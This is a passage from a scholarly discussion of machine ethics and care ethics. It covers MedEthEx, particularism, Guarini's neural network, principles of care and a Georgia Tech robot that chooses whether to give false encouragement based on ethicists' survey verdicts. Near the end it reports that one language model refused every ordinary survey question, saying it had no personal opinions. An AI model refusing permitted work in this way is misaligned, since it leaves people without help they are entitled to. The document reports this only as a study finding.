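Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have built several systems around levels of this kind. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presents MedEthEx, which advises a health worker whose patient has refused a treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist rates each option on three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect autonomy. The ratings run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. The ethicist also says which option is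 right.

In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The ethicist says to accept his refusal. In another, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer, and the ethicist says to try again to persuade him.

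| Case and option | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic: accept (right) | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Antibiotic: try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Chemotherapy: accept | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Chemotherapy: try again (right) | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Anderson and colleagues remark that linear weights are not expressive enough to relate the duties to each other, and these two cases confirm it. Let the weights be *h*, *g* and *u*, in the order of the columns. Accepting scores higher in the antibiotic case only if 3*u* is greater than 4(*h* + *g*), so *u* must be more than a third larger than *h* + *g*. Trying again scores higher in the chemotherapy case only if *u* is smaller than *h* + *g*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

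MedEthEx therefore learns clauses that each set, for every duty, the minimum by which one option must outdo the other. It derived a principle from four of the 18 possible cases, and that principle also settled the other 14. Under this principle, which is sensible and which nobody wrote in beforehand, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or give up a large benefit.

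However, much of the moral judgment goes into assigning the levels. In a third training case, a man with a large noncancerous growth on his face refuses safe surgery to remove it and has resigned himself to being an outcast. His doctor believes that the refusal comes from depression, so accepting it scores +1 for autonomy, and under the rule she should try again to persuade him. If she had concluded that he had come to terms with his appearance, accepting the refusal would score +2, and under the same rule she should accept it. The verdict depends on that one-point difference, and the doctor can assign the right score only by getting to know the man.

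A later program, GenEth, shows this dependence clearly. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, explain that it stores each case as the differences between two options, which leaves out anything the options share. If an ethicist enters two cases with identical differences and opposite verdicts, the program detects a contradiction, and the ethicist has to supply a new feature or a finer scale. In their example, a car should take control from a driver who is speeding for no good reason, but not from one who is rushing a passenger to hospital. The two cases differ in a duty to prevent imminent harm to people, which taking control violates only in the hospital case.

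The case of the woman and her reminders would produce the same kind of contradiction. The ethicist would resolve it by adding a duty to honour requests, and the program would then work until someone found a case where honouring a request was a mistake.

Both repairs succeed, so the limit on fixed weights is not a strict impossibility. For any finite list of features and options, some formula with enough interaction terms will match whatever verdicts a good carer would give. The cancellation proof rules out only formulas that give each consideration a separate, fixed weight. Philosophers disagree about whether care follows any principle that a designer could find and write down, and the proof does not settle that question.

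### Noddings and Dancy against principles

Noddings rejected principles in *Caring* for reasons that have nothing to do with computation. She thought that every principle implies exceptions, and that people who hold a principle easily become self-righteous towards people who do not. Her main target was universalisability, the idea that if I ought to do something, then anyone in a sufficiently similar situation ought to do it too. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

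1. To apply a universal principle, a person has to establish that two situations are sufficiently alike.
2. No two situations are alike in every respect, so she has to set some details aside.
3. The details she sets aside are often the ones that raised the moral question in the first place.
4. Universal principles therefore tend to miss what matters.

The third step is the weak point. "Repeat a reminder only if she asked for it" is a general rule, and it keeps the detail that matters. Noddings could answer that some other detail will matter next week. Perhaps the woman asked for reminders in front of her son, to please him, and hates them. This is a good reason to expect any rule written in advance to fail eventually, but it does not show that no correct rule exists. Noddings arguably relies on a general standard herself, since she thinks everyone should try to meet other people as one who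 cares.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, goes further and rejects generalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes as the view that morality is best understood in terms of principles. His argument starts from holism about reasons, the claim that a feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. For example, if a thing looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

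Dancy thinks moral reasons behave in the same way. Jun Kyung You, in *Moral Artifacts*, retells his example of a man who hits a woman with his car, then visits her in hospital and pays for special care. We approve of this, until we learn that he is trying to seduce her away from her partner. Now each extra visit makes matters worse. The argument then has four steps:

1. Reasons in general are holistic.
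2. Moral reasons are no exception.
3. A moral principle says that some feature always counts in the same direction.
4. So morality does not depend on principles.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, philosophers who defend principles, deny the third step. They seem to be right, because a principle can include the conditions under which a feature counts. The rule about reminders is consistent with holism, since reminding her is a kindness if she asked for it and a nuisance if she did not. Holism is therefore a serious objection to fixed weights but a weak one to rules with conditions.

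Particularists can fall back on the claim that the conditions never end. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), the philosopher Marcello Guarini considers whether principles are "surveyable", meaning short and simple enough for people to use in conscious reasoning. One of his examples could have come from a care ethicist. Because Habib is Jasmine's father, he may promise to take her to the parade. A stranger may not make her that promise without asking her parents, even if it would make everyone happier. Guarini doubts that any surveyable rule covers all the ways family, professional and other social ties affect which promises are proper.

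A machine does not need a rule short enough for a person to survey. Guarini points out that one computer operating system of the time had over 200 million lines of code, enough to fill about a thousand volumes, and that a computer might manage long principles that no person could reason with. This is a fair point against the view that complexity alone keeps care out of machines. But programmers could test an operating system by running it and seeing whether it crashed, whereas somebody would have to judge the cases to check a thousand volumes of conditions about promises and reminders.

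Mark Lance and Margaret Little, as You reports, take a middle position. They defend generalisations that hold by default but have exceptions nobody can list. Lying, for example, is wrong by default. The board game Diplomacy allows it only because the players have agreed to it, and they would not need to agree if lying were harmless anyway. Similarly, nagging someone with reminders is normally unwelcome, so it takes a request to make it acceptable. This view probably describes how experienced carers talk about their work better than either extreme does, though a designer who writes down the default still has to say when it does not apply.

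### Whether judgement must follow a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave the best-known argument on the other side in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). It concerns how anyone learns to use a word such as "right":

1. We learn the word from a limited number of examples.
2. Having learned it, we apply it to new cases, and competent speakers largely agree with each other.
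3. This would be a miracle unless the right acts had something in common that we had picked up on.
4. Whether an act is right depends on the other facts about it, so what right acts have in common must be some pattern in those facts.
5. A statement of that pattern would be a moral principle.

A care ethicist can apply the argument to carers. If a new nurse watches an older colleague care for thirty patients and then cares well for a thirty-first herself, she must have learned something that applies beyond the first thirty.

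The first two steps are hard to deny. Some philosophers dispute the third, saying that we extend words to new cases by loose resemblance, as with "game", rather than by a common feature. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept this, because resemblance is also a kind of pattern. Others say that only people who share certain concerns can see the pattern. For example, someone who did not mind humiliation might never see what humiliating acts have in common. That also seems compatible with the argument, as long as the pattern includes facts about what people mind.

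Dancy answered that a neural network might show how someone could learn right from wrong without learning any principle. The essay *Rules* similarly looks to neural networks for a kind of moral knowledge that nobody has to store as sentences. This answer counters the fifth step but not the others. A trained network is a mathematical function from descriptions to verdicts, which surely counts as a pattern. But its thousands or billions of numbers are not a principle that a person could consult or teach. So Jackson, Pettit and Smith are probably right that there is a pattern, and Dancy is probably right that people can follow it without having a principle.

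This matters to a designer because the argument would show at most that the pattern exists, not what it is.

### Three attempts at a principle of care

The care ethicist Michael Slote argues in *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007) that an act is wrong if and only if it reflects a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others in the person who does it. He draws on psychological research into how empathy develops in children. People with fully developed empathy respond more strongly to suffering they see than to suffering they only hear about, and most of us think it is worse to walk past a drowning child than not to send money to save one far away. Slote takes such parallels as evidence that our moral distinctions correspond to differences in empathy, and concludes that empathy can serve as the test of right and wrong.

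The match holds in many cases, but it depends on what counts as "fully developed" empathy. Many people find it easier to empathise with someone of their own background. Slote would presumably say that their empathy has not fully developed, but it is not obvious how he could know this without first knowing that such favouritism is wrong. His test also concerns motives, so a devoted helper who gives the wrong tablet because the pharmacy mislabelled the box does nothing wrong by it. That seems fair to her, but she could not have used the test to work out which tablet to give.

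In *The Heart of Justice* (2007), Daniel Engster defines caring as what we do directly to help people meet their vital biological needs, develop or sustain their basic capabilities, and avoid or relieve suffering, as long as we do it attentively, responsively and respectfully. He then argues that we ought to care for people in need when we can. Everyone has depended on care and will probably do so again. When we need care, we implicitly claim that people who are able to help us should do so, and consistency requires us to accept the same claim from others.

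The step about an implicit claim is open to doubt. A man might accept help gratefully but think that nobody owed it to him, and he could then refuse to help others without contradicting himself. The definition is more useful to a designer than the argument, because its aims are close to a checklist. A machine can record whether someone has eaten or is in pain. The manner of care it requires is much harder to record, and the case of the reminders depends on it. The tablet serves a vital need, but respect may require the helper to wait, and Engster's definition includes both without ranking them.

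Stephanie Collins's dependency principle, from *The Core of Care Ethics* (2015), is the most rule-like of the three. Put simply, the principle is that *A* has a duty to fulfil *B*'s interest if that interest is important and unfulfilled, *A* is sufficiently capable of fulfilling it, and the most effective way for *A* to do so is not too burdensome. Collins argues that this single principle explains and justifies care ethicists' various claims about relationships, attitudes and actions. For example, a parent has strong duties to a child partly because the child depends on that parent for so much.

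Her principle can give the right answer about reminders in both cases. If the woman asked, a second reminder does her no harm and serves an important interest. If she did not, it takes away some of her standing as an adult who runs her own life, and that loss may be too great to justify over one late tablet. But then "too costly" has to cover that kind of loss, and someone has to estimate it. Some critics will also feel that the principle gives the wrong explanation. The daughter who sorts pills with her mother on Sundays would go on visiting even if a neighbour were equally capable, and she would not describe her mother as an unfulfilled interest within her reach.

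### Which of these claims conflict

Railton defended consequentialism by distinguishing a criterion from a decision procedure, and the same distinction removes part of the disagreement here. A principle may correctly describe what makes an act caring even if carers do better when they don't think about the principle.

| | Is there a general criterion? | Should a carer reason from it? |
|---|---|---|
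| Noddings | doubtful | no |
| Dancy | no | no |
| Slote | yes, empathic concern | seldom |
| Collins | yes, dependency | not by itself |
| Jackson, Pettit and Smith | yes, some pattern | they do not say |

Noddings was mostly describing how a carer should think, and Collins can accept nearly all of that. In a statement reprinted in the online compilation *Ethics of Care*, Collins presents care ethicists' scepticism about principles as a claim about deliberation, which should include sympathy and direct attention to particulars. Noddings and Collins still disagree about whether a general account is worth having, but a carer could follow both.

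Dancy does disagree with Slote and Collins, because he rejects their criteria as well as the use of those criteria. In *A particularistic moral mind*, Marrone (2021), a critic of Dancy, attributes two claims to him. The first is that there are no general or universal moral principles, and the second is that someone who acts morally does not have principles. The second could be true even if the first is false, and most of the plausible examples of caring people who ignore principles support only the second.

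### Whether a machine could apply them

A module in a multi-theory reasoner cannot leave its criterion in the background, as Railton's Juan does, so it needs one that it can apply. Collins's principle is short enough to write as a rule:

if important(*I*) and unfulfilled(*I*) and capable(*A*, *I*) and not too-costly(*m*), then *A* ought to do *m*,

where *I* is the interest and *m* is the most effective means of fulfilling it. The rule itself would take a programmer a minute, and everything then depends on the four tests it calls.

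For a device that looks after one box of tablets, three of the tests are manageable. A pharmacist can rate in advance how much each medicine matters. A sensor can detect that the six o'clock compartment is still full. The device can sound a reminder and estimate from past evenings how often reminders work. Only the last test, whether a second reminder would be too great a burden on this woman tonight, needs the kind of judgement that the principle was supposed to replace. Even there, the device could go by whether she asked for reminders, if someone had entered that information. A machine can therefore apply the principle in a narrow setting where people have settled most of its terms in advance. In an open setting, the machine must work out for itself which of a person's interests are important, and the principle mainly restates that question.

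Slote's test does worse. Taken literally, an act fails the test if it reflects a lack of empathic concern in the agent. If a machine has no empathic concern, either all of its acts fail or the test does not apply to it. A designer could reasonably ask instead what a fully empathic person would do in the machine's place, but the machine would need a model of such a person to answer. A model good enough to do so would already contain everything the designer wanted from the principle.

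Care ethics is not alone in this, since every theory takes some judgements as input. The utilitarian principle in HERA could evaluate the lie to Mr Smith only because an engineer had entered +5 for his health. But utilitarians can treat such values as data and the comparison between them as the ethics. For Noddings, most of the ethics is working out what this particular person needs, which leaves very little for the module to do.

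### Guarini's network

Guarini (2006) tried Dancy's suggestion about neural networks in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*. He trained a simple recurrent network, a small neural network that takes in a case piece by piece and keeps a trace of what came before. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that the training set had 22 cases. Guarini labelled Jack killing Jill permissible in a case where innocent lives are saved, and impermissible in one where Jack makes a lot of money. He then tested the network on 38 more cases, and it sorted them fairly well, although nobody had given it a moral rule.

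However, the network could end up treating men and women differently unless each training case with Jack as the killer had a matching case with Jill as the killer. The cases were also far removed from care, because Jack and Jill had no history with each other, and the network could not have represented one if they had.

In a later article, Guarini examines what such a network learns, using a version with 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units that serve as a working memory, and one output unit. He trained it on 59 cases to give 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible, and tested it on 267 cases. It learned much better when it had to classify each part of a case as it arrived than when it had to give a verdict only at the end.

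Guarini found what look like principles in the network's classifications. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although it had not been trained on that sentence alone. When he replaced the act with a meaningless blank and kept the result that Jill gains freedom from an imposed burden, the network classified the case as permissible. When Jill killed Jack to gain that freedom, it classified the case as impermissible. Guarini infers that killing counts against an act, that freedom from a burden counts in its favor, and that killing outweighs the freedom. He calls this a contributory standard. In the weak form he prefers, a feature always counts in the same direction, but its weight can vary with the rest of the case.

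This counts against Dancy's hope that a network would do without principles altogether, though perhaps not by much, because a person chose the labels. Someone who thinks of killing as bad and self-defence as an excuse will label cases accordingly, and a network trained on those labels will reflect that way of thinking. A second reminder is sometimes a kindness and sometimes a nuisance, so it does not always count in the same direction. Guarini's scheme can deal with this by treating the woman's request as an "enabler", a condition that a feature needs in order to count as it does. He thinks a usable standard survives if the list of enablers is short, but is in danger if the list is too long for people to reason with. Care ethicists and their critics disagree about whether the list for care is short.

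Guarini found reclassification "more problematic" for the network. People often change their minds about one case after comparing it with another. In her article on abortion, for example, Judith Jarvis Thomson asks readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. Some readers who thought it permissible to disconnect themselves then changed their view of abortion after rape. To do this, a person has to notice that two cases are alike, look for a difference that would justify treating them differently, fail to find one, and revise a verdict.

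According to You, Guarini approached this with contrast cases, which differ in only one feature, so that a change of verdict shows what that feature contributes. Guarini found it hard to make sense of such revisions without at least contributory principles. He also argued that a designer who builds a machine unable to question its initial training assumes that the training was perfect. Wallach adds that the network could not give reasons for its classifications, and Pontier and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its lack of reflection and explicit representation.

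A revision might begin with a mismatch between the later network's verdict on a case and its internal representation of that case. Guarini measured how close the network's representations of different cases were to each other. The case of killing to escape an imposed burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network classified it as impermissible. A person in this position might feel uneasy about the verdict and reconsider it. The network had no process that could use the mismatch, although Guarini suggests that someone could add one.

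Carers constantly have to revise their judgements, usually because of something the other person says or does. Suppose the helper learns in March that the woman asked for reminders only to please her son. Every reminder since Christmas now looks like a small mistake, and the helper's calls to her son about missed tablets may too. A carer can see this at once and apologise, but a network like Guarini's would keep reminding her until someone relabelled the old cases and retrained it.

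## A robot architecture that uses expert judgements under care ethics

A designer who cannot find a principle of care could instead ask people who know the theory what it recommends in particular cases. A team at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Pennsylvania State University designed a robot architecture this way. The roboticists Ronald Arkin, Alan Wagner and Shengkang Chen worked on it with the ethicist Jason Borenstein, and Vidullan Surendran co-wrote the papers on its surveys. The project is one of very few in robotics that draw on several ethical theories and include care ethics among them.

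### From three theories to five

The original plan did not include care ethics. In *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next*, an abstract from June 2019, Wagner, Borenstein and Arkin (2019) proposed giving a robot at least three theories: utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and the theory of W. D. Ross. Ross, an early twentieth-century British philosopher, held that we have several basic duties, such as doing good and avoiding harm, and that each binds us unless a more important one overrides it in the case at hand. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that utilitarianism is easier to program than some other theories, but say this should not necessarily decide which theory a robot gets. For a healthcare robot, they suggest looking at humanism, collectivism and moral relativism.

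A month later, the same team's *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) proposed a new way to put the same three theories into a machine. The team planned to ask ethicists what each theory recommends in the situations the robot would face, and to store the answers as cases, rather than implement each theory directly. Adding a theory then takes little work, because nobody has to formalise it.

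By February 2020, when the ethicists answered the survey, the team had dropped Ross's theory and added virtue ethics, John Rawls's theory of social justice and the ethics of care. Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2022), in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, cite Held's *The Ethics of Care* for care ethics but do not say why they chose the five theories. The switch to cases probably made it easier to include care ethics, which would have been much harder to program as rules.

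The 2019 plan also gave emotions a large part. The robot was to choose between theories according to moral emotions such as guilt and empathy, and the plan included a formula for how much empathy robot *i* should have in situation *j*:

Empathy(*i*, *j*) = *a*ⱼ(*β*ⱼ − *θ*ᵢ)

Here *β*ⱼ is the power of the situation to arouse empathy, *θ*ᵢ is the robot's threshold, and *a*ⱼ, between 0 and 1, reflects how far the situation calls for an empathic response. With values of 5, 2 and 0.5 respectively, the result is 1.5. By 2022, emotions were only a possible extension, and a person chose the ethical theory beforehand. A care ethicist who values emotions as Held did might regret the change, but the formula would only have helped the robot pick a theory, not understand the person in front of it.

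### What the surveys asked

The team surveyed the public in January 2020 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 30 ethics experts invited, 22 answered a month later. Both groups considered the pill-sorting task, where the deception is false encouragement, and a game of Connect Four with a child, where an adult might lose on purpose or let the child cheat. Some versions of each scenario differed only in how well the person was doing, or in whether the person was calm or frustrated.

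Members of the public gave their own opinions, while the experts judged what decision would result if a person were using each theory, as Surendran, Melo Cruz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality*. An expert who thought care ethics was mistaken therefore still had to apply it. The experts were philosophy professors who teach ethics, a criterion that Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner (2022) admit is imperfect in *A Robot Ethics Dilemma*. Some of the 22 may have known care ethics mainly from a week of an introductory course. The survey measured what ethics teachers take care ethics to imply, and specialists in the theory might have answered differently.

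The experts answered "uncertain" even more often about Connect Four (38%) than about pill sorting (22%). Chen and colleagues excluded these answers, which is a normal way to treat missing data, but an "uncertain" given on behalf of care ethics may not be missing data. The scenario includes almost nothing about who the older adult is or what is frustrating her, and an expert who declined to choose for that reason may have been applying the theory correctly.

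### How much rests on one ethicist

When the older adult and the child had each made one mistake, only the answers under care ethics differed significantly between the two scenarios (p = 0.03125). The p-value for Kantian ethics was 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is therefore weak evidence that care ethics is more sensitive to context than its rivals, as its defenders would hope it is.

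However, one can work out from the p-values roughly how many people were behind them. Each expert judged both scenarios, so the natural test compares the two answers from the same person. Anyone who accepts deception in both scenarios, or rejects it in both, provides no evidence of a difference between them, and only the people who switch count. If the scenarios made no real difference, each switch would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance that all *n* switches go the same way is then

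*p* = 2 × (½)ⁿ,

where the 2 allows for either direction. Six switches give exactly 0.03125, and five give exactly 0.0625. No other split among up to 22 experts produces either number.

| Mistakes | Theory | Reported p-value | Split that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Care ethics | 0.03125 | 6 to 0 |
| One | Kantian ethics | 0.0625 | 5 to 0 |
| Serious | Care ethics | 0.001 | 11 to 0 |
| Serious | Utilitarianism | 0.002 | 10 to 0 |
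| Serious | Kantian ethics | 0.0323 | none |

The contrast between care ethics and Kantian ethics in the case of one mistake seems to depend on one expert's pair of answers. If one of the six had said "uncertain" about either scenario, care ethics would also have had a p-value of 0.0625. One more switch under Kantian ethics would have made that result significant too. The exclusions make such accidents more likely, because an expert who is uncertain about either scenario is dropped from the comparison. If uncertain answers were equally common under every theory and independent between the two scenarios, only about 0.78 × 0.62 = 48% of the pairs would remain, or 10 or 11 out of 22.

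The number of comparisons weakens the result further. Testing five theories at the 0.05 level gives a fair chance of finding a difference by luck. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.01 here. Six unanimous switches are too few to meet that threshold, which requires at least eight.

The results for serious mistakes are much firmer. Eleven experts switched under care ethics and ten under utilitarianism, all in the same direction, and both results would remain significant after the correction. (The figure of 0.0323 for Kantian ethics matches no exact test with up to 22 pairs. It may be a misprint for 0.0313, which a split of six to none would give.) But the theories mostly agree here, so care ethics does not stand out. Chen and colleagues report that judgements under utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, care ethics and virtue ethics, and those of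 the general public, were all more cautious about deceiving the older adult than the child. Where care ethics does seem distinctive, the evidence comes from one person.

It is also unclear what the experts were responding to, because the scenarios differ in the person's age, the risk, the kind of deception and the wording. In a later set of surveys by the same group, *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues warn that differences between such scenarios could come from trivial features of the text, such as the word "game" appearing in only some of them. One comparison in those surveys, which ran in early 2023, gave a stronger result. In it, 26 people would accept deceiving a child who is learning to swim but not an older adult sorting pills, and 7 would accept the reverse (p = 0.0009).

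### From survey answers to a gesture

The architecture uses case-based reasoning, a method in which a program deals with a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. As Chen and colleagues describe the pill-sorting version in the architecture paper, it works as follows:

1. A detection module reports two facts about the person: whether her performance is acceptable or poor, and whether she is calm or frustrated.
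2. Somebody has already chosen which set of cases the robot will use. There is one set for the general public and one for each of the five theories.
3. The robot searches this set for the case nearest to the present situation, for example by the straight-line distance between their features.
4. The case contains a probability for deceiving and a probability for telling the truth, both derived from the survey. The robot picks one of the two at random in these proportions, a technique called roulette wheel selection.
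5. The robot then picks a gesture that expresses this choice, again at random so that it does not repeat itself, and performs it.

In the paper's example, the robot is a NAO, a small humanoid, and it uses the utilitarian cases. An older adult makes a mistake but stays calm and is doing acceptably overall. The roulette wheel lands on deception, and the robot performs a movement called Happy Motion 1.

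This robot applies one theory at a time, whereas HERA displayed its verdicts side by side. Care ethics therefore affects what the robot does only if somebody has selected it. Surendran and colleagues hope that a robot may one day use features of the interaction to choose the theory. The robot would then need a further judgement about which situations call for care, and the survey did not collect judgements of that kind.

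The random choice in the fourth step is the strangest part of the design. Suppose that, of 22 experts answering for care ethics, 3 accept false encouragement, 14 reject it and 5 are uncertain. If the designer leaves out the uncertain answers, as the analysis did, the robot deceives the woman with probability 3/17, or about 0.18. If she makes the same mistake on four Sundays, the probability that it deceives her at least once is 1 − (14/17)⁴ ≈ 0.54. None of the experts recommended giving her false praise one week and the truth the next. Fourteen said never to give false praise, and three said only that it was acceptable. If she notices the deception on the fourth Sunday, she will have reason to doubt what the robot told her on the first three.

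The team could reply that people are inconsistent too. Arkin and colleagues begin their 2019 plan by observing that someone may decide differently when facing the same situation again. In *A Robot Ethics Dilemma*, Borenstein and his co-authors add that if people cannot agree on the right action, a robot could arguably do something that at least some of them would find reasonable. But they think this is easier to defend when little is at stake, and a wrong dose of medicine can be serious. A designer could follow the majority, but it might be better to keep the uncertain answers as a third option, so that the robot asks the woman a question or calls a person whenever many experts could not decide.

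### Cases as a way to encode a theory

Unlike fixed weights, stored cases let the same factor count differently in different situations. Each of the four combinations of performance and mood has its own probabilities, so frustration can count in favour of encouragement when the woman is doing well and against it when she is doing badly. Nobody has to anticipate this with an interaction term or state the principle behind it. Experts can judge a case without being able to explain their judgement in general terms, which is how Noddings and Dancy think moral judgement normally works. Arkin and colleagues cite a 2003 system by Bruce McLaren as an earlier use of cases in machine ethics.

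A case library is also easy to inspect. *Robots, Case-based Reasoning, and ChatGPT* (Arkin, Borenstein and colleagues, 2023) contrasts case-based systems with ChatGPT on this point. If a daughter wants to know why the robot flattered her mother, an engineer can show her the case the robot retrieved and how the experts voted.

With only two yes-or-no features, however, using the library involves hardly any reasoning. Only four situations are possible, and if the set contains a case for each, every new situation matches one of them exactly. The distance is then always zero, and the robot is looking up an answer in a four-row table. Guarini's network at least had to generalize from its training cases to new ones.

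Chen and colleagues say that they can easily add more features, but each one doubles the number of situations, just as it doubled the number of interaction terms. Ten features give 1,024 situations, so an expert who judged all of them under five theories would have to give 5,120 answers. In practice, the designer would collect only some of these answers. For the rest, the robot would use case-based reasoning to find the nearest judged case, and this step can go wrong.

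Suppose the designer adds a third feature, whether the woman has asked the helper to be frank with her. The library contains two cases:

| | Performance | Mood | Asked for frankness | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | poor | frustrated | no | encourage her |
| Case B | acceptable | calm | yes | tell the truth |

Today she is doing badly, is frustrated, and has asked for frankness. This situation differs from case A in one feature and from case B in two, so the distances are 1 and √2 ≈ 1.41. The robot retrieves case A and gives her the false encouragement she has asked it not to give. A sensible helper would see that her request makes case B the better guide. The designer can make the robot retrieve case B by giving the request more weight in the distance formula, for instance a weight of 3. But using the same fixed weights in every case is close to the principle-based encoding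 that the cases were supposed to replace.

Noddings complained that anyone who applies a universal principle must first decide which situations are sufficiently alike. Someone who reasons from cases must decide this too. An experienced carer judges similarity partly by knowing the person, while the formula has to define it for everyone in advance.

### What reaches the robot

The robot receives a number labelled "care ethics" that is derived from experts' yes-or-no answers. The experts may well have thought hard about what care requires, but the robot does not receive their reasons, which in this scenario matter for what to do next.

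The 2023 surveys of the public suggest that people can answer "no" for different reasons. Among people who rejected all false encouragement by a human instructor in pill sorting, 48% mentioned the danger of a serious or fatal mistake, 24% mentioned confusion or damage to the older adult's confidence and trust, and 24% said that lying is wrong. A helper who worries only about the dose could praise the older adult and later move the pill without telling her. To someone who worries about her trust, this would be worse than the original lie, because it deceives her twice. The stored cases do not show which of these concerns led to a "no".

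The relationship is missing as well. A case records how the woman is performing and how she feels, but not whether the helper is her daughter or a robot she has just met, or what history they share. Melo Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity between robot and person may be relevant and that they did not explore it. In *A Metaethical Reflection*, Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner (2022) partly agree with the care ethicist. They write that rigid rules would ignore differences between individuals, and that acting ethically towards someone can require a detailed profile of that person and an assessment of their emotional state. They also ask whether a robot should put family first, as people may have good reason to do, and leave the question open. The architecture includes the emotional state, in its simplest form, but not the profile.

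The robot's two features, emotional state and performance, may also be the wrong ones. When Melo Cruz and colleagues asked people to explain their answers about pill sorting, one person across three surveys mentioned that the older adult was calm, and nobody mentioned frustration. The researchers could not draw specific conclusions about whether either feature affects how acceptable deception is, but the robot finds its cases using only these two. The people surveyed were not ethicists, and an expert thinking about care might well pay more attention to frustration. Still, the team chose the features before it had evidence that they were the ones that mattered.

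The robot has no step for checking how the woman responded to its gesture. If she is still there and makes another mistake, it will classify her again as calm or frustrated and draw again. Chen and colleagues say that the robot could add new cases as it interacts with people, which would be a start on Tronto's last phase, but they do not say what would count as a good outcome. If the robot kept a case whenever the woman went on sorting, it would learn what keeps people at the task, which might include flattery.

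The action set is fixed too. The robot can deceive her or tell her the truth, but it cannot offer to do the last row with her or suggest a box with larger compartments. The designers could ask experts what a caring helper would do and store their suggestions as actions, which would improve the architecture without changing its structure. These open-ended answers would be harder to count but would reflect more of care ethics.

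In its present form, the project shows that one can add care ethics to a multi-theory robot fairly easily if ethicists judge the cases beforehand and supply only their verdicts. The same procedure would work for any theory under which 22 professors are willing to judge cases. The verdicts can fairly be called judgements made under care ethics, but a robot that uses them is not reasoning as a care ethicist would.

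### Trials, robots and language models

In July 2022, Chen and colleagues were still implementing the architecture and planned to test it on physical robots, with people judging whether its actions were acceptable. The 2023 abstract mentions software and robots that the team had developed. The publication list on Arkin's university page, *Ronald Craig Arkin*, includes no title up to April 2026 that announces a trial of the architecture with people, and his most recent papers on robot ethics are about autonomous weapons. *A Metaethical Reflection* concludes that there were too many concerns, technical and otherwise, to deploy a robot that tries to reason about ethics like a human.

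One of those concerns was whether the answers apply to robots, since the original scenarios described one human helping another. Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *From HHI to HRI*, called this largely an open question. The group's later surveys partly settle it for the general public. In pill sorting, 76% of responses opposed deception by a person and 86% opposed it by a robot, though that figure was 77% when people also watched videos of the robot. The experts who answered for care ethics did not take part in a similar follow-up. Their answers might change more than the public's because, on some accounts of care, encouragement from a machine that feels nothing is a different act from encouragement by a nurse.

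In October 2023, the group gave six language models, including GPT-4 and Claude, the same questions that 82 members of the public had answered (Rogers, Webber and colleagues, 2024, *What Should a Robot Do?*). On pill sorting, every model that answered agreed with the majority that the robot should not deceive. One model, Cohere's Coral, refused every question because it had no personal opinions. The models and the public differed more over games. People were fairly willing to let a robot lose on purpose, especially to a frustrated player, while most of the models rejected this as unfair. GPT-4 was the exception and came closest to the human majority overall. It disagreed only when a child had made a poor move. In those cases it answered that the robot should lose deliberately, while majorities of 54% and 52% said it should not.

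The researchers asked each model about each scenario only once, and all six models are now long out of date, so the results are no guide to current ones. The question in the 2023 abstract was whether ChatGPT would lean towards formal ethical theories or the morality of ordinary people, but Rogers and colleagues tested only the second possibility. They did not ask any of the models to answer as a care ethicist, or compare the models' answers with those they already had from 22 experts.

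## Care values translated into robot design

The Georgia Tech robot looks up what ethicists said about care when it has to choose a gesture. Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher of technology, proposed applying care ethics earlier, while people are still designing the robot. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (van Wynsberghe, 2016), she says her approach concerns the ethics of designers, users and regulators, and she leaves the ethics of the robot itself to machine ethics. A robot designed this way has to fit into a place where people look after each other, and not make that harder, but it does not have to reason about care.

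### Van Wynsberghe's method

Van Wynsberghe set out her method, care-centred value sensitive design, in *Designing Robots for Care* (2012). It builds on value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed so that designers of computer systems would consider moral and social values throughout their work. Critics objected that value sensitive design lacked an ethical basis for choosing those values. Van Wynsberghe took her values from Tronto's four elements of care, although she often calls the last one reciprocity instead of responsiveness.

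*When Should We Use Care Robots?* describes values in this tradition as non-functional requirements, the engineering term for demands on how a system does its job. For example, a lifting robot's function is to move a patient from a bed to a chair, and a non-functional requirement might be that the patient can see the nurse's face on the way.

Designers describe a case under five headings: the context, such as a hospital ward or a private home; the practice, such as lifting or bathing; the actors; the type of robot; and the way the four elements appear in what people do. The type of robot depends on whether it assists a carer, enables her to do more, or replaces her. The designers then follow six steps:

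1. They observe the care practice before the robot arrives.
2. They work out how the four elements appear in it and who has which responsibility, including whatever currently goes badly.
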